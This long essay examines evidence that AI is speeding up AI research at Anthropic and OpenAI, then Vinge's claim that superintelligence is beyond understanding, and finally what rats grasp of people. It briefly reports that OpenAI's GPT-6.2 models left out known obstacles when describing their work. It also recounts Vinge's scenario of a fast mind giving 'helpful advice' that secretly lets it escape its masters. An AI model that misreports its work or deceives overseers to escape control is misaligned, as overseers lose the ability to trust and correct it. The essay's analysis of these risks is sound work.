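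Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that this meant about two years of progress in one. METR's overall estimate was that the current pace is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

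Anthropic had been more cautious in its own documents. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, it found no sustained doubling of pace that it could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi compares that card with later estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The table combines his figures with those from Lorica and Infobae.

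| Estimated speed-up | Who made it, and from what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | The company's estimate of itself |
| 1.7 | Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 | METR, including unreleased models | Relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check |
| 1.4 | METR, with other companies' models added | No longer measures Anthropic alone |
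| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR, analysing the benchmarks in different ways | The answer depends on the method |
| Up to 12 | Anthropic staff, asked about their own work | Quick, informal polls |

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Without them, the recent scores look more like a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Outsiders therefore couldn't have seen most of the acceleration themselves.

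METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and 80% of that increase came from AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. But the 80% is much less certain than the 1.9. A new training method that people discovered without AI would change the graph in the same way, so METR had to estimate AI's contribution from interviews and internal data. It also warned that the old pace may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

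The staff's answers are the weakest evidence. People using the most capable internal model said in October that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight. In a review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even accurate answers wouldn't imply that the company moves 12 times as fast. If its staff did 55% of their work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, they would finish everything in about half the time.

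### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the details could help other companies speed up. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much", and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

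His reason for the redactions is plausible, but they leave readers relying on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of fast progress. On the other hand, the result surprised people who were well placed to predict it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a large one.

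The wording of such estimates can also mislead, because "not yet a factor of 2" and "about twice as fast" can describe almost the same estimate. In August Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

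The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. METR's reviewers agreed with the company in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

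METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But one change of slope can't support much extrapolation, because a pace that rose from 1 to 1.9 and then stayed there would fit the published figures about as well as one that is still climbing.

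### Research without people

The people METR interviewed said that most research at Anthropic advances with AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish summarized the findings as showing that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI grouped its models' research tasks by how long they would take a person. Naam reports that on tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. On tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed human intervention.

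Research consists of long chains of short tasks, so an agent that succeeds on 86% of short tasks can still fail at most long projects. If a five-hour project has 20 steps of 15 minutes, and each one succeeds 86% of the time, all 20 succeed only about 5% of the time. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better than this, while one that doesn't notice them will do worse, because later steps build on the error.

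Chan and colleagues cite more encouraging cases. One automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though they caution that workshops can have laxer standards than the main programme. Other AI systems found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. In some situations, AI also predicts more accurately than experts which ideas will work or which next step is worth taking. This ability may matter most, because people still mostly choose the direction of research themselves. However, predicting whether someone else's idea will work is easier than thinking of a good one.

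OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found Astra met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework, while Sol did not. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to meet it. This classification is a judgement of what the model can do, not a measure of how much faster OpenAI's research has become. The system card reports that both models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when they described their work, which is a serious fault in a researcher who isn't closely supervised.

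### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects it to do so autonomously one day. But in a September 2026 guest essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog, he estimated that this feedback would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

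Naam's case starts from the gap between benchmarks and real research. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five more points on its index roughly double the length of task a model can do. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks of about four hours at the same 80% success rate. Yet on OpenAI's internal research tasks, its models achieved that rate only at a length of about 15 minutes, a sixteenth of what the rule predicts. The July result was also close to the average for the first seven months of 2026, so Naam saw no sign of rapid growth.

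He is right that benchmarks make research look easier than it is. The flat trend is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the models. As the models improve, staff give them harder tasks, so the success rate can stay level while the models become much more useful. The data also end in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Naam next argues that AI research has diminishing returns, and that keeping progress accelerating despite this would take exponentially more computing and money, which no company can supply for long. In a follow-up essay, he argues that large swarms of cooperating agents are less effective than many people believe, so extra copies of a model would not easily make up for the shortfall.

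His final point, in Smith's summary of the debate, was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. That was a fair reading of the public data in September. METR's assessment is now evidence against that claim, at least for one company and on an index that outsiders can't check. His conclusion could still be right, since AI can double the pace of research while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

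In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI would have had to multiply research effort roughly tenfold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 for the loop to sustain itself. If the loop is five times too weak, the low end of Naam's range, AI multiplied research effort by about 1.6; if it is ten times too weak, the high end, by about 1.3. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would put the loop within a factor of two of sustaining itself. Much of the disagreement between Naam and the optimists therefore depends on how far the engineers exaggerate, and METR's low opinion of staff surveys is a reason to think they exaggerate a good deal.

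In the Noahpinion article *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress has cost more. They conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which supports Naam's argument.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing that AI has quickly overtaken most people wherever it can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and that AI research is such a field. He adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed and can work around the clock, so one automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person (42 times, for a person working 40 hours). The comparison is good for tasks such as making a program run faster, which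 an agent can test in minutes. It is much weaker for ideas that can be checked only by training a large model, because a faster agent still has to wait for the chips to do the training.

Smith thinks the dispute matters less than its participants believe, because he expects the present rate of progress to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, even without an intelligence explosion.

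### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what risks and rules the researchers foresaw.

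Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about how soon and how fast this would happen, and the academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did. One company researcher defended the word "singularity" in Vinge's sense, as an event horizon the researcher could not see past.

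Press coverage overstated the study's results. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the 25 said automation could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues found only that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as though it would naturally follow from automation, which doesn't mean they thought one likely. The other two disliked the term.

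The sample can't represent the field either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25, about one in seven, took part. The researchers found ten of them through personal contacts or recommendations, and most of the others through papers and workshops on closely related subjects. Some of the counts are also unclear. According to the summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal or government use. In the detailed results, only 20 answered clearly. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep such systems internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers. Claude sorted the interviews into these categories.

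Events have so far favoured the majority on this question, since the models that account for most of Anthropic's measured acceleration were still unreleased in October 2026. The researchers who expected public release also had a good argument, raised in ten of the interviews, that companies need revenue and investors and so have to sell what they build. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra fits that argument. Both views can be right if companies use a new model internally for some months before selling it.

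A year later, Chan and 21 co-authors published their warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The group thinks AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. It also argues that governments should prepare before an explosion starts, because there may be no time afterwards. Pachocki's and Clark's signatures show that senior people in the industry share the concern, but neither is an independent source on how well his own company's systems work.

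One of the paper's calculations shows why full automation could matter so much. OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) a day. In tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could generate 20 million researcher-days of work every day, though the paper allows for an error of about tenfold in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing to run than today's models, and it uses all the computing that now serves OpenAI's customers. It also leaves out the experiments that 20 million researchers would want to run.

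Chan and colleagues' forecast that AI could complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028 depends on METR's time horizon continuing to double about every three months, as it has since 2024. Starting from Mythos Preview's three hours in spring 2026, nine doublings would bring the horizon to about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months instead, as it did earlier, it would reach about 43 hours by then, or one week of work. They call such extrapolations tentative. They also acknowledge that two of the three estimates they rely on for the returns to research have ranges extending well below 1, which would mean progress slows down. They think AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but is probably getting close.

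### Good's mechanism so far

The best-tested claim in Good's argument is that machines can help design better machines. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and each generation of models helps to make the next. The critics who said that machines could never contribute to better successors were wrong.

But Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that outperforms its designers, and today's systems still depend on people to choose the questions and decide when a result is good enough. This is closer to the partnership between people and machines that Good expected to come before the ultraintelligent machine. Results from such a partnership are a poor guide to what machines would do alone. Research might speed up enormously because the machines would no longer have to wait for people, or it might go wrong because people had been supplying the judgement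 that made the machines' work useful.

METR ruled out *faster* growth in training computing as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not find that computing had stopped growing. A self-sustaining loop has to keep accelerating without any such growth. The most direct test would be for a company to hold its staff and chips constant for a year and see whether its models still improved faster and faster, but no company racing its rivals is likely to try that. Chan and colleagues propose a more realistic approach, in which governments require companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. With several years of such figures, economists could begin to estimate how much of the acceleration would continue if the outside inputs stopped growing.

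## In what sense would a superintelligence be beyond understanding?

Vinge expected self-improving machines to become minds that nobody can make sense of, though people might instead understand them fairly well. His strongest statement of this view is in Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), an interview that Elon University's collection of predictions dates to 1995. He said he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". His arguments support this view much better for some meanings of "understanding a mind" than for others.

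### The wall, the dog and the merging minds

Vinge, who came to the idea through fiction, wrote in his 1993 essay that novelists who tried to work out carefully what technology would do increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier writers had set their galactic empires millions of years ahead. If superhuman machines were only decades away, even a story about travel between planets would have to take place after the machines arrived, among characters no human author could write. A novelist can invent a character stronger or richer than she is, but to write the thoughts of a much more intelligent character, she would have to think of them herself.

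Novelists' difficulty in imagining a future with superintelligence may show only that they can't supply the details. One participant in a July 1998 email exchange, *Re: The Singularity*, argued that science-fiction writers are always wrong about the future, and are in trouble only when they can't project anything at all. He thought people could still predict some limits on what would happen, imagine many possibilities, and very likely understand an explanation of whatever came true.

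Vinge's example of the fast dog is a better argument, because it is about minds instead of novels. He thought a dog's mind, sped up, would gain no human insight even in a thousand years of thought. By analogy, a person with unlimited time could still never have a thought that comes easily to a strongly superhuman mind. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. So he attributed the dog's failure to how its mind is organised, and the analogy works only if human minds have a similar limit. Hanson denied that they do, because people have language and abstract thought.

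Vinge's third argument is about how the minds would communicate and change, and it doesn't depend on how intelligent they are. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. In a 1996 sketch attached to his replies to critics, he imagined a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, whose boundaries keep changing. Large minds form to work on a hard problem and then split into smaller ones, perhaps of human size. He compared them to bacteria, which pass genes to one another, and to companies, which can fail without losing what their people know.

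Suppose a thousand such minds merge to design a power station and later split into six hundred, each with some of the memories. If one of the original thousand had made a promise, it is unclear who would have to keep it. Vinge thought the usual ideas of good and evil might not fit such cases, because they assume "isolated, immutable minds". Ordinary human minds would raise the same problem if they ran as software that could merge.

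### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

When critics attacked this claim in 1998, Vinge separated a mild version from a strong one. He considered the mild version, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable", very credible. He still leaned towards the strong version, that superhuman minds would be unknowable, partly because of an analogy with networks of computers. But he admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that any mind with human-level cognition could understand higher ones, at least in a general way.

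He had also begun to take seriously a less extreme possibility, that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's. It would base its decisions on the results of an enormous amount of unconscious processing, so it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People could talk to it fairly normally, but it might be unable to explain why its hunches were right, just as most people can't explain how they recognise a face.

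Hanson found the mild version too vague to be worth much debate. In the email discussion among Finney and colleagues, he concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". But Vinge also made a stronger claim. After he retired from teaching, he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world that followed would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In 2008 he said that he believed in the event horizon more strongly than most people did, and that a goldfish could not understand the interview he was giving (Orban, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, 2024).

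### Five meanings of "understand"

A goldfish doesn't understand people in any sense, but a person might understand a superintelligence in some senses and not in others. The table separates five meanings of "understanding" and applies them to a patient whose surgeon is about to remove her appendix.

| Sense | What it requires | The patient and her surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its actions | Saying what the mind will do next | She can't say where he will cut |
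| Predicting its effects | Saying what the mind will bring about | She expects to wake up without an appendix |
| Following its reasons | Seeing why it chose one action over another | She can follow some of them if he explains |
| Grasping its design | Knowing in general how it works and what it aims at | He has a human brain and medical training, and wants her to recover |
| Knowing what it is like to be it | Knowing how things feel from its point of view, if they feel like anything | She knows roughly how long concentration feels |

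A patient can understand a surgeon well enough to let him operate, although she can't predict a single cut. Meteorologists likewise know a great deal about how the atmosphere works but can't predict the weather a month ahead. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that someone could learn everything about a bat's sonar without knowing what it is like to perceive the world that way.

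People can understand reasoning to different degrees. They may follow a plan once someone explains it, even if they would never have thought of it. They may also check every line of a million-line proof and still never see why the theorem is true.

A mind can also offer reasons that aren't its real ones. Vinge imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The masters might follow every argument he gave for the advice without seeing that it was meant to help him escape.

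### Predicting from what a mind wants

Bostrom objected that if nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence, nobody has any reason to try to influence it. A team choosing between two designs, for example, would have no grounds for preferring one. The strong claim could still be true, but nobody can consistently hold it and also give advice on how to build such machines. Vinge came close to doing both. In 1993 he wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions so that things turned out less badly. In 1998 he added that if the change came slowly, speculating about what superhumans might be like was a matter of life and death.

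Bostrom thought people could predict a good deal from a superintelligence's values. A mind with very advanced technology can make the world match its wishes, so someone who knows what it wants knows roughly where the world is heading. He pictured the future as a set of tracks, each leading to the state with the most of some particular value. If a machine's only aim were to turn matter into as many park benches as possible, observers with a general grasp of its design could predict that it would make a great many, even if they knew almost nothing about the actions it would take.

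Some of these forecasts don't depend on knowing what a superintelligence values. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Almost any goal, including making benches, takes matter and energy, so minds with very different aims would have the same reason to collect them. Bostrom later developed this idea into a general thesis called instrumental convergence.

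The hard part would be finding out the machine's goals. In 1998 Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. By *Superintelligence* (2014), he thought such mistakes were easy to make. Developers now train AI systems largely by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than by writing in goals, so they can't simply look up what a system's goals are.

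Bostrom also conceded that knowing what a machine values may not be enough to understand it. If a machine wanted the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible, people might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would produce that pleasure, or to imagine how it would feel. He accepted that in this sense superhumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but he didn't think this would stop people from making useful predictions about them.

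### What insects get right about people

In the 1998 discussion, the programmer Hal Finney argued that the comparison with lower animals supports a milder conclusion than Vinge's. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so he asked instead whether they can predict the human behaviour that matters to them. Butterflies treat people as large animals to avoid, which is right often enough to be useful. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived successfully alongside people without any idea of what a person is. He concluded that people might likewise predict some of what superhuman minds do while understanding almost nothing about their thoughts.

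But Finney's examples are mostly of insects whose rules worked. A butterfly that flees from large moving shapes may escape a collector's net, but that rule doesn't help when a farmer ploughs up the meadow where its caterpillars feed. Farming has probably killed far more butterflies than collectors have, and nothing in a butterfly's model of the world connects the plough with anything people want. Finney's argument shows that some prediction is possible across an enormous gap in intelligence, but it gives much less reason to think the predictions would cover the events with the largest consequences.

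### Selection, economics and physics

Hanson's main complaint was that calling the world after superintelligence "unknowable" stopped people from thinking about it. Some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse that world, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge didn't, but he defended such speculation as enjoyable and, if the change came slowly, vital. Hanson thought the future would get gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looked, as usual, with no point at which prediction became impossible.

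An earlier message, *Incomprehensible Minds*, describes how people could use what they already know about minds to imagine a "zoo" of possible ones, work out the advantages of each, and ask which kinds selection would favour. Economics could then help predict how those minds would affect the world, even if nobody knew what they were thinking about. For example, if a firm can copy a skilled mind for almost nothing and run each copy for a dollar an hour, competition should push the hourly wage for that work down towards a dollar.

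The forecast requires separate minds that compete. In a 1998 comment, Yudkowsky asked whether superintelligences would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would even be more than one distinguishable agent. If the copies merged, as in Vinge's sketch, there might be no market and no wages.

An economic forecast could also be correct and still omit the end of humanity as we know it. Sullivan told Finney and colleagues that if people dissolved into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", an economist might observe only a modest rise in output.

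Nielsen pointed out that a useful prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was very likely. Nielsen also looked for limits that apply to any mind, which let forecasters rule out some futures. Even a superintelligence almost certainly can't send signals faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that no computer can solve certain problems efficiently.

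Physicists may discover new limits on what a superintelligence could do before anyone builds one. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts known since the 1920s. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure, but he accepted Nielsen's examples as exceptions. Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not very interesting, and the speed of light, for instance, has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would keep people alive.

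### Does the horizon move?

Some critics thought that people would understand superintelligence by becoming more intelligent themselves. Michael Lorrey, another member of the email list, compared the singularity to a horizon. He thought nobody would ever reach it, because people who use technology to increase their intelligence also see further ahead. Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on who is looking, and he thought the future had already become unpredictable for most people.

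Moravec had made this objection to Vinge in person at a 1982 conference at Carnegie Mellon. Vinge recalled to Orban that Moravec agreed with everything he said except the word "singularity". Moravec thought the change would look smooth to anyone who took part in it, and he intended to "ride that curve". In *Mind Children* he wrote that, from today's vantage point, the words "postbiological" or even "supernatural" best described the future, but he was still willing to forecast it. Vinge mentioned one of Moravec's scenarios, in which old-style humans keep the Earth while machines compete ruthlessly everywhere else.

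Kurzweil also expects to take part in the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he compared it to the event horizon of a black hole and conceded that biological brains can hardly imagine what a civilization trillions of times more intelligent would think. But he thought people could still say something meaningful about life after the singularity, just as physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes without going inside one. His argument supports the view that people could understand superhuman minds and their effects in general terms, but not that they could follow those minds' thoughts in detail.

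On 19 September 1998, Vinge agreed that "horizon" was a better description of the singularity for someone who became superhuman. But he still preferred the word "singularity", partly because the change would probably be as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. People had coped with earlier changes because human minds are flexible, but he doubted that this flexibility would be enough for this one.

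His other reason was that a horizon suggests a traveller who is still the same person on arrival. A four-cell embryo grows into a child who includes everything the embryo was, but it would be odd to say that the embryo learned arithmetic when the child did. In 1993 he had raised the same doubt about people who live indefinitely. Their minds would have to keep growing to avoid endless repetition, and he wondered what fellow feeling such a mind could have with the person it once was.

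Vinge is right that the horizon reply changes the question. Even if our successors understand superintelligence, people who stay as they are won't understand it unless somebody can explain it to them. Lorrey's evidence is also weak. He claimed that some people alive in 1998, such as those in hunter-gatherer tribes, already couldn't understand the internet culture of the time. But a child from such a tribe can grow up to be a programmer, so the difference between the two groups is education, which couldn't close the gap between a goldfish and a person.

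A chain of intermediate minds might help humans understand a superintelligence, with each mind explaining the one above it to the one below. Some of the explanation would probably be lost at every step. If each mind passed on nine-tenths of what it understood, about a third would remain after ten steps.

### Losing to a stronger chess player

Yudkowsky uses chess to explain more exactly why people might predict a mind's effects but not its actions. Nobody can predict every move of a stronger player, such as Deep Blue, without playing just as well. But a weaker player can be almost certain that the stronger one will win. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

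Suppose a chess player guesses each of her opponent's moves correctly half the time. Her chance of predicting all 40 of those moves in a game is then about one in a trillion. But if her opponent's rating is 1,000 points higher than hers, she can use the standard rating formula to predict that the opponent will score about 99.7% of the available points over a long series of games.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explained what a weaker chess player knows about a stronger one. Suppose the weaker player estimates the probability of every move Kasparov might make, and a machine then picks moves at random with those probabilities. She is as uncertain about each of the machine's moves as she is about each of Kasparov's. But she should expect the machine to play much worse, because choosing randomly among plausible moves will sooner or later produce a blunder. She knows that Kasparov's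 moves, whatever they are, will work together to produce a win.

Strictly, this rules out only predicting every move by her own thinking. She can predict some forced moves, and if she has a copy of a chess program, she can run it to see what it will play. With enough time, she might also work out the moves of a player whose only advantage was speed. It is much harder for her to predict an opponent who sees things she wouldn't notice however long she looked.

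Effects are also unusually easy to predict in chess because everyone knows what the players want, whereas people may not know what a superintelligence wants. If two superintelligences had opposite aims, people couldn't predict which would succeed from knowing only that both were brilliant, just as a beginner can't predict the winner of a world championship match.

Unlike in chess, nobody has a complete list of the moves that are possible in the real world. Yudkowsky gives the example of medieval craftsmen who receive detailed drawings of an air conditioner. They might manage to build it and still be surprised when cold air came out, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. If someone told them beforehand that it was for cooling a room, they could predict its effect without understanding the reasons for its design. They could probably learn those reasons too, but only with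 a teacher.

### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

A machine that designs a smarter successor can't predict everything the successor will do, just as a weaker chess player can't predict all of a stronger opponent's moves. If it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked how the machine could still trust its successor.

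In the standard theory of rational choice, an ideal agent works out the consequences of every option and picks the one with the best expected result. The designer can't evaluate building the successor this way, because it can't work out what the successor would do in every situation it might meet.

Fallenstein and Soares therefore looked at machines that rely on proofs. In a simple version, one part of the machine generates possible actions, and another part carries out an action only if it comes with a valid proof that the action meets a fixed standard, such as keeping a reactor below a certain temperature. Engineers could replace the first part with a far more intelligent one whose output nobody could foresee. Every action would still meet the standard, provided that the rules of proof were sound and the machine's description of the reactor was accurate. People who understood only the general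 design could then predict that the reactor would stay below that temperature.

The difficulty begins when the machine designs a successor that checks its own proofs. Both machines use the same rules of proof, T. The designer can show that its successor will act only on what the successor proves in T, but it also has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. So for each action, the designer needs a proof in T of the statement "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".

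In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can also prove S. Suppose an action would overheat the reactor, and let S be the statement that this action is safe. If T could prove "if T proves S, then S is true", it would also prove that the action is safe, and the safeguard would allow it. A machine with sound rules therefore can't give a general guarantee for a successor that uses the same rules.

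A machine that uses a stronger set of rules can justify trusting a successor that uses a weaker one. Suppose T1 consists of T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on up to T100. A machine that starts with T100 can approve a successor that uses T99, which can approve one that uses T98. The hundredth successor uses plain T and can't approve another. These later machines could still be much faster and much better at finding proofs, but each would have to use weaker rules than its designer, even though it is supposed to be smarter.

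Some ways of getting around Löb's theorem let machines trust their successors too freely. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. The machine proves that its successor will press the button, so it puts this off. Each successor reasons the same way, and none ever presses it.

Fallenstein and Soares used formal proofs because they knew of no better formal model of reasoning about a mind in general terms, but they didn't expect real machines to rely entirely on proofs. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that uses probabilities instead and comes to trust its own later judgement. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later consider a statement likely, it considers the statement likely now. The method needs far too much computing to be practical. Trusting one's own future opinions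 is also easier than trusting a new machine that might have different aims.

### How far Vinge's argument reaches

Vinge's conclusion is strongest as a claim about predicting a superintelligence's actions. The chess argument supports that claim better than his own analogies do, because it applies to any mind that chooses better than people can, however that mind works. His case is much weaker for the effects of those actions, since people who know what a mind wants can often predict the outcome. His best reason to doubt such predictions is that minds that keep merging and splitting may not want the same thing for long.

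Vinge's example of the fast dog makes it plausible that people would never come up with some of a superintelligence's ideas by themselves. It doesn't show that people couldn't follow those ideas with help, because the dog has no teacher and couldn't understand one.

He gave less reason to think that people couldn't grasp a superintelligence's general design. He described one such design himself when he wrote about minds that share thoughts, copy themselves and merge, an idea he reached by thinking about ordinary computer networks. He is probably right that people wouldn't know what it is like to be such a mind, but zoologists don't know what it is like to be a bat and can still predict when bats will leave their caves and what they will hunt.

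## What can and cannot a rat understand about people?

In his comparisons with dogs and goldfish, Vinge assumes that we know what animals fail to understand about us. Rats are a better test case, because psychologists have studied them for more than a century and people have lived alongside them for much longer.

### The prime-number maze

The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) wrote in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that rats can't run "prime number mazes" however much training they get, because "they simply lack the relevant concept". In such a maze, a rat might have to turn right at branches 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, and go straight at all the others.

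Chomsky cites no experiment, and nobody seems to have published one. Such an experiment would also be hard to design. Rats can learn long, arbitrary sequences of turns, so a rat could memorize the prime branches up to 13, perhaps from the smell and feel of each junction. To show that it had learned the rule, it would have to turn correctly at branches 17 and 19 the first time it reached them. Failing wouldn't show that it couldn't learn the rule, because it might only have lost count.

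The closest real experiments are probably those of the psychologist Walter Hunter, who removed the landmarks. In his "temporal maze", an animal kept returning to the same junction and had to turn, for example, left twice and then right twice. The junction always looked the same, so the animal had to remember its earlier turns. Hunter (1929) repeated his conclusion that an animal can't use the feel of a left turn as a signal to go right one time and left another, unless it also has cues from its surroundings. But rats easily learn ordinary mazes with turns in any order.

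In 1943 Harold Schlosberg and Alan Katz reported that rats could learn a pattern like left-left-right-right when they worked a lever instead of running a maze. An animal that can't learn such a pattern is very unlikely to learn one based on prime numbers, but a rat's failure on one piece of equipment doesn't prove that it can't learn the pattern at all. Chomsky's "however much training" is therefore a stronger claim than any experiment could establish.

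### How well rats count

To use prime numbers, a rat would need to know exactly how many branches it had passed. Cox and Montrose (2016), in *Quantity Discrimination in Domestic Rats, Rattus norvegicus*, gave untrained rats a choice between two amounts. The rats chose the larger amount at 2 against 1, 3 against 2, 5 against 3 and 6 against 4, but not at 4 against 3, 5 against 4 or 6 against 5. They succeeded when the smaller amount was at most two-thirds of the larger and failed when it was at least three-quarters. Sixteen is 94% of seventeen, so a rat relying only on this sense of quantity would have almost no chance of telling the sixteenth branch from the seventeenth.

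*Evidence for a Mixed Timing and Counting Strategy in Mice* describes experiments in which Francis Mechner required rats to press one lever at least 8 or 16 times before switching to another. After training, the rats appeared to count the presses, though a rat that presses at a steady rate could also rely partly on how much time has passed.

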